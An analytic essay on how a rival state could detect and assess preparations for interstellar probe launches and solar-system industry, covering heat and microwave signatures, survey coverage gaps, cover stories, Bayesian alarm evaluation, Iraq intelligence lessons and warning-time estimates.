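Microwaves are much harder to contain. If 1% of a one-gigawatt beam leaked evenly in all directions, within a band one megahertz wide, the leak would have a brightness of about 3,600 janskys at one au. That is more than a million times the faintest signal that large radio telescopes can detect. Lazio argues that a narrowband source drifting across the sky would look unlike anything in nature, and an array of radio dishes could distinguish it from satellites near the Earth. Of the signals in this list, leaked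 microwaves are probably the hardest to mistake for a natural object. A builder could avoid microwaves by using cables, lasers or local solar panels.

Ordinary radio messages leak less. Lazio considers a probe with an antenna like Voyager's, whose beam covers about 0.002% of the sky at any moment. A larger antenna would narrow the beam further, and laser communication would make interception at least another 10,000 times less likely.

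**The launch flash.** A launcher that is 50% efficient turns as much energy into heat as it gives the probe. Accelerating the 20-kilogram fusion probe to half the speed of light on the long coilgun track takes about half an hour, during which the launcher produces about 1.6 × 10^14 watts of heat, eight times the power humanity uses. If the launcher radiated this heat as fast as it produced it, it would be about as bright in infrared as a 400-kilometre asteroid at the Earth's distance from the Sun. The much smaller laser for the Proxima swarm, if it were in space and wasted as much power as it emitted, would be as bright as a 14-kilometre asteroid at that distance for eight minutes.

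Both are bright enough to detect, but short. NEO Surveyor's field of view covers about 12 square degrees, or 1/3,500 of the sky, so it would almost certainly miss a single flash. A long campaign would be easier to catch. To send 1,000 probes in a month, the laser would have to fire for almost a fifth of the time. A telescope that checked the right patch of sky at four separate times would then have a slightly better than even chance of seeing it fire, although probes would already be on their way.

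### Collectors turned edge-on

Stone suggests that a builder could hide a growing swarm for a time, partly because collectors about a millimetre thick would be "essentially invisible" from the Earth if seen edge-on. The geometry is correct, since a collector one kilometre square and one millimetre thick has an area of a million square metres when seen from the front but only one square metre from the side.

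A working collector has to face the Sun, however, and beyond the Earth's orbit that means roughly facing the Earth too. For a collector *r* au from the Sun, the largest possible angle α between the directions to the Sun and to the Earth is given by

sin α = 1/*r*.

Seen from a collector 2.7 au from the Sun, the Earth is never more than about 22 degrees from the Sun. If the collector squarely faces the Sun, at least 93% of its area is therefore always visible from Earth, allowing for foreshortening. At 1.5 au, close to the orbit of Mars, the angle can reach 42 degrees and the visible area can fall to 75%.

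The builder could turn the collectors away from the Sun to keep them edge-on to the Earth, but they would lose most of their power. At 2.7 au they would collect at most 37% of the normal amount, nothing when the Earth was directly between them and the Sun, and about 24% on average over a full cycle. This would slow the growth that the builder was trying to hide. The very light foils that Sandberg now prefers could not turn away from the Sun, because they need the pressure of sunlight on their faces to hold them up.

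A working collector that orbits closer to the Sun than the Earth does will sometimes appear edge-on from the Earth. At Mercury's average distance, it shows the Earth less than a tenth of its area for about four days at a time, twice every 116 days. But collectors spread around an orbit would reach this position at different times, so most of the swarm would always be visible from the front or the back. The back of a thin collector is about as warm as the front.

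Stone's claim does hold in several situations:

- **Idle collectors.** A builder could make collectors in advance and store them edge-on, or folded. A square kilometre of millimetre-thick collector, packed solid, fills a cube ten metres wide, which in the asteroid belt would be more than 1,000 times too faint for Rubin.
- **Small installations.** In the asteroid belt, anything below the limits worked out above would escape both surveys. A builder that starts with one square kilometre and keeps doubling passes NEO Surveyor's limit after fewer than two doublings, so this protects only the beginning.
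- **Sites just ahead of or behind the Earth.** On the Earth's own orbit, a collector 10 degrees ahead of the planet faces the Sun almost at right angles to the line of sight and shows only 9% of its area. It is also close, so a large one would be easy to see anyway.
- **Sites behind the Sun.** Stone also proposes mining asteroids on the far side of the Sun, and this is the better hiding place. A telescope near the Earth that cannot look closer than 45 degrees to the Sun misses half of the Earth's orbit at any moment. An asteroid on a circular orbit at 1.1 au would stay out of its view for about three and a half years at a stretch.

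Stone is only about 20% confident that anyone could conceal a swarm in these ways, and doubts that the concealment would last long. The geometry supports that doubt for a swarm in the asteroid belt. Whether anyone could hide a swarm on the far side of the Sun depends on whether somebody has put a telescope there.

### Gaps in present coverage

Coverage is best in Earth orbit. The US military's network of radars and telescopes tracks tens of thousands of objects, down to about ten centimetres across in low orbits. Commercial satellites photograph the ground sharply enough to show a laser array several kilometres wide. None of these instruments can see inside a factory, so the most revealing parts of the small programme, the replicator and its sail, could stay hidden until launch.

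**Space near the Moon** is harder to monitor. A sphere that reaches the Moon's orbit has more than 700 times the volume of one that reaches geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator. Radar echoes also weaken with the fourth power of distance, so an object near the Moon returns an echo about 20 billion times weaker than the same object 1,000 kilometres away. Large radars can still produce detailed images once their operators know where to point them. Lazio shows an image of an asteroid at about the Moon's distance with details less than four metres across. Optical telescopes can also find objects there, since a dull 10-metre spacecraft in full sunlight would be about magnitude 15, though the Moon's glare hides anything that appears close to it.

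Beyond the Moon, small spacecraft soon become too faint to track. The same 10-metre spacecraft would fade below Rubin's limit about 28 million kilometres from the Earth, which it would reach in about two months if it left at 5 kilometres per second. After that, a rival would have to rely on the craft's last known course, which would be out of date if the craft changed direction.

**The lunar far side** never faces the Earth, so only spacecraft can observe it. The best images of the whole Moon have a resolution of about 100 metres, according to Lazio. NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has photographed part of the surface at about half a metre, enough to show the Apollo landing sites. A complete map at that resolution would contain tens of trillions of pixels by Lazio's count, and a rival looking for new construction would need to remake it regularly.

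Heat would be quicker to check, because a thermal camera can detect a building without resolving it. Lazio imagines a 30-metre factory at 1,000 kelvin on a surface at 100 kelvin, inside a pixel one kilometre wide, and calculates a contrast of about 1%. Lazio treats brightness as proportional to temperature, which holds only at very long wavelengths. Total emission rises with the fourth power of temperature, so the factory would emit nine times as much as all the ground in the pixel. Even at 300 kelvin, it would add about 7% to the ground's emission. A hot factory on a cold surface should be easier to find than Lazio suggests, if a thermal camera passes overhead.

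**The sky close to the Sun** is the largest gap in coverage. Telescopes on the ground cannot observe faint objects in the Sun's glare. NEO Surveyor will look to within 45 degrees of the Sun, closer than its predecessor could, but *The Sensitivity of NEO Surveyor to Low-Perihelion Asteroids* (2024) finds that some asteroids on very elongated orbits could still take many years to enter its view. Mercury, which Armstrong and Sandberg chose as the site for their mines and collectors, never appears more than 28 degrees from the Sun, so NEO Surveyor will never survey it.

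Solar observatories monitor this region, but their cameras are designed for the Sun's outer atmosphere and record only fairly bright objects. The swarm would eventually dim the Sun, but sunlight naturally varies by about 0.1% over the solar cycle. A swarm that blocked that much light would already intercept about 20 billion times the power that humanity uses. A much earlier warning would have to come from infrared observations.

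**The asteroid belt** is fairly easy to survey for large objects, but it contains very many of them. Lazio quotes projections from *Predictions of the LSST Solar System Yield* (Kurlander, Bernardinelli and colleagues, 2025) that Rubin will bring the catalogue to more than a million asteroids in the main belt and more than 100,000 near the Earth. A site in the middle of the belt also spends about five of every 15 months within 45 degrees of the Sun, where neither survey could follow it well.

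Even among near-Earth asteroids, astronomers knew of only about 38% of those larger than 140 metres at the end of 2022, according to *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model* (2023). The paper predicts that this will rise to 82% after NEO Surveyor's first five years. The known share is much smaller for objects tens of metres across, which might be large enough for a first factory.

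### How little anyone has searched

Astronomers have looked for Dyson swarms around other stars and for radio signals from other civilisations, but have made few searches for alien technology in the solar system, which Ellery calls a much-neglected area of this research. Lazio tests the hypothesis that alien objects are present in the solar system today and cannot rule it out. Existing data give only "extremely crude upper limits", and some fairly large probes or structures could have gone unnoticed.

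Lazio's survey of spacecraft images includes metre-scale pictures of about 1% of Mars, and pictures of Mercury with a resolution of about 250 metres. A structure a kilometre wide would fill less than one pixel in images of almost all the surfaces of Saturn's moons. Nobody has photographed most of the small bodies at close range.

Finding an object is also much easier than recognising it as artificial. The square-kilometre sail in Lazio's example would be easy to detect, but it would be catalogued among hundreds of thousands of ordinary asteroids. A spectrum could help to identify it. When the apparent asteroid 2020 SO was found in an orbit unusually similar to the Earth's, astronomers took its spectrum and concluded that it was probably a rocket stage from a 1966 Moon mission. But spectra need a lot of telescope time, and astronomers might not have taken this one if the orbit had been ordinary.

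Other oddities remain ambiguous. The infrared telescope WISE found several asteroids whose spectra did not match their expected temperatures, but Lazio notes that models of asteroid heat contain too many uncertain quantities to show that anything artificial was involved. "Dark comets" accelerate slightly without any visible gas. The cause is probably natural, but human spacecraft engines could easily produce the same acceleration.

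Ellery is pessimistic about chemical evidence. He reviews the processes a self-replicating machine might use to extract metals, silicon and ceramics from asteroids, and finds that most of the leftovers are clays and other minerals that also occur naturally. An efficient machine would leave little waste because it would reuse its by-products and repair its broken parts. Marks from digging would be hard to recognise on asteroids that are loose piles of rubble. Ellery considers the Moon a better base for manufacturing, and suggests that nuclear reactors there would leave unusual isotope ratios, though searching for them would probably require samples.

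A rival's task is in some respects easier than the ones Lazio and Ellery consider, which involve objects that may be millions of years old, may no longer work, and could be anywhere. The rival would be looking for a working, growing industry whose first machines had left the Earth or the Moon on rockets that the rival could have tracked. Ellery's argument about waste also assumes a machine designed for economy, and a builder racing to double its industry every few months might tolerate much more dust, heat and scrap. But these works show that instruments alone will not be enough, and that a new entry in an asteroid catalogue could remain unexamined for years.

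### What a rival would have to add

One estimate posted online suggests that about 100 telescopes could watch an asteroid belt for large interstellar ships arriving in a star system, with one more for each planet and its moons, and others for the icy bodies beyond Neptune. The estimate does not address launch preparations, and it assumes ships as visible as Project Daedalus, a 1970s design weighing 54,000 tonnes.

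NEO Surveyor's schedule gives another estimate of how many telescopes would be needed. Mainzer and colleagues plan roughly 630,000 observations in five years, with four observations of each patch to establish that something is moving. At that pace, one telescope covers about 1,000 square degrees a day. The band of sky within 40 degrees of the planets' orbital plane is about 26,500 square degrees, so about 26 such telescopes could check all of it every day. Three or four might be enough to check it every week or so, which would still be frequent relative to the doubling time of an industry that doubles in months. At NEO Surveyor's development cost of $1.2 billion each, 26 would cost about $31 billion, though later copies should be cheaper.

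The telescopes' positions would matter more than their number. Three telescopes spaced evenly around the Earth's orbit could see any site on that orbit, including one directly behind the Sun. They would miss Mercury, which appears no more than about 40 degrees from the Sun even from the orbit of Venus. To see Mercury, a rival would need an infrared telescope that can look much closer to the Sun, or one that orbits about as close to the Sun as Mercury does. The rival would also want a telescope well above or below the plane of the planets, to catch heat from radiators that face away from the Earth.

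Near the Earth and Moon, the most useful additions would be satellites in lunar orbit that regularly photograph the far side and measure its temperature, and telescopes dedicated to tracking departing craft. The rival would also need wide-field cameras that watch continuously for launch flashes, and radio arrays to detect stray microwaves. To check suspicious asteroids, it would need reserved time on large telescopes and a few fast spacecraft ready to fly past. Lazio thinks that even 100 spacecraft touring asteroids would be unlikely to find a probe by chance, but a single visit to an asteroid already under suspicion could settle what years of distant observation had not.

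The rival would also need data that it controlled. The United States funds both surveys, so if the suspected builder were American, another state might not want to depend on either survey. Mainzer and colleagues plan to send the positions of moving objects to the international Minor Planet Center within about 72 hours on average, but to release images only every six months.

A single measurement of an asteroid's heat and colour is hard to interpret, because natural asteroids differ so much. A change is much more informative. If an asteroid becomes ten times brighter in infrared over two years without coming closer to the Sun or the telescope, that needs an explanation. To notice such a change, a rival must have measured the asteroid before any industry arrived.

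## Telling launch preparations from ordinary space industry

If a rival noticed an asteroid brightening, the builder would probably offer an explanation, such as mining. Mines, solar collectors and launchers all have ordinary commercial uses, and several companies already plan to build them. The rival has to judge what the equipment is for, and it could miss a real launch programme or see one that does not exist. Figures below without a named source are again simple calculations.

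### A swarm that begins as a mine

Stone describes how a Dyson swarm could grow out of asteroid mining. In the story, advanced AI arrives in 2030 and speeds up robotics. The United States and its partners build lunar bases, and most countries come to accept that private companies may sell what they mine in space. One or two companies dominate asteroid mining and acquire claims to many asteroids. One of them then starts making solar panels from the material it mines, and uses the power to mine more. Its existing equipment gives it a lead of about five years, and nobody catches up.

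For much of this time the company could describe its work truthfully. A mine needs power, so collectors beside an asteroid would surprise nobody. Stone suggests that the owner could keep them there for a long time and say that they only supplied the mine. The company would not have to break any clear rule either, so a rival could not simply wait for a violation. US law and the Artemis Accords, a set of principles that the United States and its partners have signed, let companies keep what they mine in space. Some lawyers argue that the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids this, but Stone considers building a Dyson swarm legal at present.

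Stone's 20% estimate for short-lived concealment applies to this cover story as well as the hiding places discussed above. But even a short deception could leave rivals far behind. A fifth year would take the swarm from the 80-fold growth in Stone's example to about 150-fold, so one more year of successful cover would nearly double what rivals must build to catch up.

One commenter on Stone's essay doubts that anyone could do this secretly. Most of the technology does not exist, and the groups working on parts of it, such as extracting materials in space or beaming power, are separate and short of money. The commenter compares the gap between their work and a self-replicating factory in deep space to that between a medieval blacksmith and a gigafactory. A joint research effort larger than the Apollo programme might close the gap quickly, but it would be very conspicuous.

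This is a good argument against a programme that is secret from the beginning, but it is weaker against Stone's story, in which the company develops the technology openly, sells its products and changes its purpose later. Everyone would know about the effort and have an ordinary explanation for it. Stone also suggests that a country might build up slowly with equipment it already had in space, or act while its rivals were too busy competing for survival on Earth to respond.

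### Projects that would share the equipment

The largest such project is already public. On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellite communications in the United States, approved SpaceX's request to launch a million satellites to serve as data centres (CBS News, 2026, *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites*). These Starmind satellites would be 70–75 metres in size and orbit at altitudes of 500–1,002 kilometres (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). SpaceX must launch the first by November 2033, half by November 2038 and all of them by November 2040 (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*).

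SpaceX hopes to start much sooner. Its *S-1/A* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares, gives 2028 as the earliest date it expects to deploy its first computing satellites. The company aims to add 100 gigawatts of computing power a year, which would take thousands of launches and about a million tonnes of cargo annually. By the end of March 2026, it had launched about 7,400 tonnes in total. If solar panels turn a third of the sunlight into electricity, 100 gigawatts requires about 220 square kilometres of them, compared with the one square kilometre that Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for taking Mercury apart starts with. SpaceX also warns investors that the timeline may be impossible to determine and that orbital computing may never be commercially viable.

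Traffic on this scale would make a small shipment easy to overlook. Space Daily's *Louisiana built stages of the Saturn V rockets that carried astronauts* (2026) describes plans for a $100 billion launch site that could eventually handle thousands of flights a year by Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, with the first planned for 2029. The current Starship is designed to carry 100 tonnes to orbit. The machinery that NASA researchers thought could start a lunar industry weighs at most 41 tonnes, or about 0.004% of the cargo that SpaceX wants to launch each year. Jonathan McDowell, who keeps a public catalogue of objects in orbit, told Scientific American that even a very small failure rate would leave a very large number of dead satellites. Observers would have to track those too.

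SpaceX also intends to build a mass driver, or electromagnetic catapult, on the Moon. *Strategic Implications of Lunar Mass Drivers as a Dual-Use Technology* (Sonntag, 2026) examines a superconducting design with a 147-metre barrel. The machine would weigh about 372 tonnes with its support systems and could launch a tonne every two minutes, or about 260,000 tonnes a year, using 20 megawatts of power. Several start-ups are working on electromagnetic launchers, and Sonntag believes that China considers them central to its plans for lunar industry. Existing launchers can handle only small payloads. cislunarspace.cn's *SpaceX and xAI Propose Lunar Electromagnetic Catapults* (2026) cites an estimate from Sonntag's report that a commercially viable lunar system could be ready by the mid-2030s with enough funding.

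Sonntag is worried about weapons launched from the Moon, but the reasoning also applies to interstellar probes, because a peaceful mass driver looks the same as a hostile one. They differ only in their payloads and where those payloads are going.

Space solar power is less advanced. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) reports that the first demonstrations took place in the previous two years, and describes two approaches. One beams power to the ground as microwaves or laser light, and the other uses large mirrors to reflect sunlight onto existing solar farms. A powerful laser for beaming energy would have much in common with one for pushing sails.

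Asteroid mining is even further off. Spacecraft have brought back only samples, and SpaceX lists asteroid mining among possible future markets that do not exist yet. According to Stone, companies such as AstroForge and Karman+ have raised tens of millions of dollars for it. Mining would be a poor cover story for the next few years, since a large asteroid mine would attract attention by being the first. Orbital computing would be a better cover because it gives a company a commercial reason to build enormous areas of collectors.

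A company might not need a cover story. SpaceX's prospectus lists "Kardashev Type II status", which means using the full energy output of the Sun, as a long-term aim. Sonntag quotes Musk as saying that a lunar base could produce 100 terawatts of solar-powered AI satellites a year and accelerate them to escape velocity with a mass driver. That would add about five times humanity's present power use every year. Such an industry would be the beginning of a Dyson swarm, built openly to sell computing. Its owner might have no plans for other stars until later, so a rival that knew the owner's present intentions perfectly still could not predict a launch from them. The rival would also need to know how quickly the owner could convert the equipment for interstellar launches.

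### Ranking the signs

A sign is strong evidence of launch preparations if they usually produce it and ordinary space industry rarely does. The table ranks four signs from strongest to weakest. The ranking is a judgement, since nobody has data on interstellar launches.

| Sign | Possible ordinary explanations | When a rival could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Probes that carry both a replicator and a brake for interstellar speeds | Almost none | Very late, and perhaps never if the builder assembles them indoors |
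| Launchers much faster than deliveries within the solar system require | Scientific probes, weapons | During construction of a long track or large laser array |
| Aim points far from the planets' orbital plane | Solar observatories, asteroids on tilted orbits | During construction if the launcher is fixed, otherwise when it fires |
| More power than the declared customers need | Expansion ahead of demand, the owner's own computing | Early |

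**Probes.** A replicator alone would prove little, because it would also be useful for building industry on the Moon. But a lunar replicator could use chips from Earth, while one bound for another star would have to make its own. A very compact machine that can make all its own parts, including chips, would therefore be more suspicious than a large one that needs regular deliveries. Unlike ordinary spacecraft brakes, a brake that can shed thousands of kilometres per second has no use inside the solar system.

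**Launch speed.** At the Earth's distance from the Sun, an object needs to move at about 42 kilometres per second relative to the Sun to escape the solar system. The Earth already moves at about 30, so a launcher near the Earth needs to add only about 12 more, plus a little to overcome the gravity of the Earth or Moon. In 2006, NASA's New Horizons probe left the Earth fast enough to escape the solar system. Exceeding solar escape speed is therefore a reason to ask questions, but not strong evidence of a programme to settle other stars.

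The mass driver in Sonntag's example would launch cargo at well below this speed. Its length and acceleration imply a launch speed of about 1.8 kilometres per second, which is less than the Moon's escape speed of 2.4. With the same acceleration, a track a little over six kilometres long could throw cargo out of the solar system. But a craft that barely escaped the Sun would take far longer than Voyager 1 to reach another star.

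A probe at 1% of the speed of light moves at 3,000 kilometres per second, about 70 times the solar escape speed of 42 kilometres per second. A coilgun accelerating it at 10,000 times Earth's gravity would need a track about 46,000 kilometres long to reach that speed. Few customers within the solar system would have a use for even 100 kilometres per second. Cargo at that speed would cover the distance between the Earth and the Sun in 17 days, but would need a powerful brake on arrival. A launcher designed for hundreds of kilometres per second would therefore be a much better warning sign than one that just exceeds solar escape speed.

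Lasers are harder to judge, because the same array might both beam power and push a sail. How the owner uses it could help to distinguish the two, since most power customers want a steady supply, while a launch laser releases stored energy in a burst lasting minutes and has to follow a small, rapidly accelerating target. Very large energy stores beside a laser would fit a launch programme better than a power business, though they would also fit a weapon.

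**Aim.** The planets all orbit within about seven degrees of the Earth's orbital plane. Alpha Centauri lies about 43 degrees south of it, so a fixed launcher pointing there would be hard to explain as a way to supply Mars. But Wolf 359, less than eight light years away, lies almost exactly in the plane. If nearby stars were spread evenly, about one in six would lie within ten degrees of it. Observers also can't tell where an electronically steered array will send its beam before it fires. Aim is most useful in combination with speed, since a very fast launcher pointing at a nearby star has few ordinary explanations.

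**Power.** A rival could estimate a builder's power from the area of its collectors and compare that with what its customers buy. It could also compare the metal a mine could produce with the metal it ships. At 50 megajoules per kilogram, a reasonable figure for an energy-intensive process, one gigawatt could produce about 630,000 tonnes a year. If hardly any metal leaves the mine, the owner is probably using it to expand, and continued expansion would make the mine dangerous.

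This check would not work for a data centre, because its product is information and its largest customer may be its owner. SpaceX develops its own AI models and could use almost any amount of computing. Poor sales would also prove little, because young industries often lose money while they grow. Kovac reports that SpaceX's launch business lost $542 million in the company's first quarter after its shares began trading. Rivals can, however, compare what they observe with a published plan. The FCC approved Starmind for particular low orbits around the Earth, so if the satellites started moving into orbits around the Sun, SpaceX would have to explain why.

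### What an alarm is worth

Even a fairly good test produces mostly false alarms if real launch programmes are rare. Bayes' rule shows how much an alarm should change a rival's belief:

P(launch | alarm) = *hp* / [*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)],

where *p* is the probability of a launch programme before the alarm, *h* is the hit rate (the share of real programmes that trigger the alarm) and *f* is the false alarm rate (the share of innocent ones that do).

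Suppose that 1% of large space projects are preparing an interstellar launch, and that an alarm is triggered by 90% of these and by 10% of innocent projects. Out of 1,000 projects, 9 of the 10 launch programmes would trigger the alarm, and so would 99 of the 990 innocent projects. Only 9 of the 108 alarms would be correct. An alarm therefore raises the probability that a project is a launch programme from 1% to about 8%, which is a good reason to investigate, but the project is still probably innocent. These inputs are only illustrative, and nobody knows what percentage of large space projects would really be launch programmes.

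| Hit rate | False alarm rate | Probability that an alarm is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 8% |
| 100% | 10% | 9% |
| 90% | 1% | 48% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90% |

With these inputs, reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last few real programmes. A rare and specific sign, such as an interstellar brake, is therefore much more useful than a large field of collectors.

Several weaker signs can also add up. If a project triggers two independent alarms, each as reliable as in the first row, the probability rises to 45%, and a third raises it to 88%. But the signs are unlikely to be independent. A company that builds orbital data centres on the Moon would have a lot of power, a fast launcher and automated factories for the same innocent reason. Once the rival has seen one of these, the others raise the probability much less than the calculation suggests.

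The absence of an alarm also changes the probability, which in the first example would fall from 1% to about 0.1%. That figure depends on a hit rate of 90%, and a rival looking for the wrong equipment may have a much lower hit rate without knowing it.

### Both errors in Iraq

Iraq's nuclear programme provides documented cases of both errors. Before the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited the nuclear sites that Iraq had declared, but neither they nor foreign intelligence agencies recognised the size of Iraq's secret programme. Iraq was enriching uranium with calutrons, which use large magnets to separate isotopes. Foreign analysts did not expect to find calutrons because the United States had used them in the 1940s and then moved on to more efficient methods.

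During the war, coalition aircraft bombed the main calutron site at Tarmiya without knowing what it was for. An Iraqi defector described the programme after the fighting ended, and in June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks taking calutron parts out of a site they had come to inspect. Analysts had seen some of the buildings but expected a different technology. A rival that expected someone to dismantle Mercury could similarly overlook a laser array and a few very small probes.

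In October 2002, US intelligence agencies made the opposite mistake when most of them judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. One of their main pieces of evidence was that Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. CIA analysts believed the tubes were for centrifuges, which also enrich uranium. Specialists at the US Department of Energy thought the tubes were more likely for artillery rockets, since Iraq had used similar ones in rockets before.

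The IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council in March 2003 that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded later that month. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for weapons after the invasion, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it.

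The tubes were weak evidence because Iraq might have bought them whether or not it had a nuclear programme. The earlier failure made the problem worse. A US presidential commission found in 2005 that analysts who remembered how much they had missed before 1991 started by assuming that Iraq was hiding weapons, and when they found little evidence, they took this as a sign that Iraq was hiding them well. If a rival reasons like this, an innocent space company has almost no way to clear itself, because the rival would take an empty asteroid as a sign that the real factory was somewhere else.

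### People, messages and supply chains

Someone who works on a project can often explain things that telescope images don't show. A satellite image might show a large laser, but an engineer would know whether its software was written to track sails or receivers of beamed power. Intercepted messages or stolen files could contain a list of target stars or the design of a brake. These sources can also mislead. An Iraqi informant code-named Curveball made up a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories, and US officials repeated it in public before the 2003 invasion.

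Purchases and public documents may be easier to check. Orders for unusual optics, superconductors or nuclear fuel would narrow down what a builder was making. Companies that need licences and investors also have to describe their plans, which is why SpaceX disclosed that it intends to build a lunar mass driver. A government programme could avoid most of this disclosure.

A highly automated industry would weaken several of these sources. It would employ few people who could defect or talk to a journalist, and perhaps only a handful would know the whole plan. Factories that use lunar or asteroid material would buy less from outside suppliers. Their machines could communicate by laser, which is very hard to intercept. The rival might have good human sources while people were developing the technology, then lose most of them when machines took over and the industry grew fastest.

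Supply chains may remain useful for longer, because advanced chips are hard to make. SpaceX is working with Tesla and Intel on chip production on Earth, and the probe that Borgue and Hein proposed would need chips from Earth for each copy. While a builder still needed chips from Earth, a rival could use chip shipments to estimate how many machines the builder was adding in space. Once the builder could make chips in space, the rival would lose this source of information, and an important limit on the builder's growth would be gone.

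Automation could also create new sources of intelligence. AI systems that ran thousands of factories would need detailed plans and records, and a rival that broke into their computers might learn more than any single employee could have revealed. But the builder could use AI to defend those computers or fill them with false records. It is unclear which side would gain more, so a rival could not count on hacking to replace the human sources it had lost.

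## Estimating the warning time

A rival's time to act depends on how much the builder's industry still has to grow when the rival recognises it, and on how fast it grows. Every number in this estimate is uncertain. Figures below without a named source are again simple calculations.

### The formula

Suppose that an industry has power *P*ᵣ when a rival recognises it as preparation for a launch, and that its power doubles every *T* years. After *t* years, its power is

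*P*(*t*) = *P*ᵣ × 2^(*t*/*T*).

The builder can launch once its power reaches *P*ₗ, the amount that a launch requires. Setting *P*(*t*) equal to *P*ₗ and solving for *t* gives the warning time *W*:

*W* = *T* × log₂(*P*ₗ/*P*ᵣ).

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to come. An industry that has to grow a thousandfold needs about ten doublings, so rivals would have about ten years of warning if it doubles every year. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) makes a similar calculation to find when humanity's growing demand for energy would match the Sun's entire output.

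The rival cannot use all of this time. It first has to confirm what it has seen, decide what to do and reach the target, so the time it has to spare is

*U* = *W* − (*t*_confirm + *t*_decide + *t*_reach).

If *U* is negative, the rival arrives after the first launch.

The doubling time matters much more than the quality of the telescopes. A rival that could recognise an industry at a tenth of the power would gain only 3.3 doublings of warning. If the industry doubled every year instead of every month, the warning would be 12 times as long.

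### Worked cases

The table assumes that the rival recognises the industry when it reaches one gigawatt, an amount of heat that NEO Surveyor should be able to detect in the asteroid belt. The power needed for a launch is the energy supplied to the launcher divided by the time the builder takes to gather it. Launching a 500-tonne probe at half the speed of light requires supplying 1.4 × 10^22 joules. Gathering that energy over a year takes 440 terawatts, about 22 times the power humanity uses today. Growing from one gigawatt to 440 terawatts is a 440,000-fold increase, or about 19 doublings. The table's three doubling times are assumptions rather than forecasts.

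| What the builder can do | Power needed | Doublings after 1 GW | Warning if *T* = 5 years | Warning if *T* = 1 year | Warning if *T* = 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch a 500-tonne probe with no brake each year, at half light speed | 440 TW | 18.7 | 94 years | 19 years | 19 months |
| The same with a fusion brake | 300,000 TW | 28.1 | 141 years | 28 years | 28 months |
| Launch a 500-tonne replicator with a fission brake each year, at a tenth of light speed | 180 TW | 17.5 | 87 years | 17 years | 17 months |
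| Launch a 100-kg replicator with a fusion brake each month, at a tenth of light speed | 110 GW | 6.8 | 34 years | 7 years | 7 months |
| Launch a 30-gram probe with no brake each month, at half light speed | 0.3 GW | −1.7 | None | None | None |
| Match humanity's present power use, without launching anything | 20 TW | 14.3 | 71 years | 14 years | 14 months |

A heavy probe gives a long warning unless the industry doubles very quickly, but the first launch could still come long before a Dyson swarm was complete. At 440 terawatts, the builder would be using about a trillionth of the Sun's output and would need almost 40 more doublings to use all of it.

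The 30-gram probe needs less power than the rival's threshold, so it could leave before the rival recognised anything. That probe cannot stop, but one that can may need hardly any more energy. The 260-gram craft with a graphene sail, which starlight could slow down, would need about 10^15 joules to reach 4.6% of the speed of light. This assumes that half of the laser's electricity becomes light and about 5% of the light's energy becomes motion. Collecting that energy over a month would take an average of 0.4 gigawatts, which is also below the threshold.

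A rival therefore could not detect the smallest programmes from their power use and would have to rely on other signs, such as the construction of a laser array. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory, also on a Chilean mountain, took about ten years to build, but robots might need much less time. The warning would also begin only when the rival realised the array was for launching replicators, not for science.

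The last row of the table is for a rival that fears the build-up more than the launch. It assumes that everyone else stays at today's level. If the rest of the world grew at the same rate as the builder, the builder would never catch up.

The table also assumes that the builder uses all its power for launches. If it used only 1%, it would need 6.6 more doublings, which would add almost seven years to the warning if its power doubled every year. But a rival should not count on this, because a builder in a hurry could divert everything to its launcher for a month, then go back to growing.

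### Late recognition, stored energy and changing growth

The next table shows how four changes would affect three of these cases, starting from a doubling time of one year.

| Change | 500-tonne probe, no brake | 100-kg replicator, fusion brake | 30-gram probe, no brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 years | 7 years | None |
| The rival recognises the industry at 1 TW | 9 years | None | None |
| The builder stops growing and stores energy | Little change | 4 years | None |
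| Each doubling takes 10% longer than the last | 49 years | 9 years | None |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 9 years | 5 years | None |

**Late recognition** is likely if ordinary industry in space is already large. If SpaceX met its target for orbital computing, a one-gigawatt plant would equal only 1% of the capacity the company added each year, and a rival might not find an industry suspicious until its capacity reached a terawatt. A rival that waited from one gigawatt to one terawatt would lose ten doublings of warning time, however long each doubling took.

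Stored energy helps a builder most when its industry grows slowly. The builder can stop expanding at any point and save its output for a launch. The fastest schedule is to keep growing until saving the energy still needed would take 1.44 doubling times (1/ln 2), and then stop. If the industry doubles every five years, this cuts the warning for the 100-kg replicator from 34 years to about nine. If it doubles every month, saving gains almost nothing, because the industry will produce more energy in the next few months than it has produced so far.

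The energy store itself could reveal the preparations. At one megajoule per kilogram, roughly what good batteries hold, the 100-kg replicator would need about 300 million tonnes of batteries. The 30-gram probe would need about 830,000 tonnes, which would be much easier to explain as backup for a power grid. A 26-megawatt plant, well below the threshold, could charge the smaller set in a year.

**Slowing growth** lengthens the warning for heavy probes, and a hard limit lengthens it far more than a gradual slowdown. Suppose the industry doubles every month until it has 1% of the power needed for the 500-tonne probe, then reaches a limit like the heat problem on Mercury and adds only a fixed amount each month. The last 99% would take almost 12 years instead of about seven months. Slower growth doesn't change the warning for the 30-gram probe, because its builder doesn't need to expand its industry.

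Growth could also speed up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which compares industrial growth with the growth of living things, points out that evolution cannot take a large loss now to build infrastructure for faster growth later. But the builder of a planned industry might spend years on better factories while its power hardly grew, and a rival that measured the doubling time during those years would greatly overestimate its warning time.

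Early measurements could be misleading in Armstrong and Sandberg's model. Power grows in five-year cycles at first, so the first square kilometre of panels would work alone for five years. The total would then grow nearly 700-fold over the next five. A rival watching only the collectors during the first period would measure no growth, although the mine would already be sending up material.

### Why the growth looks harmless until late

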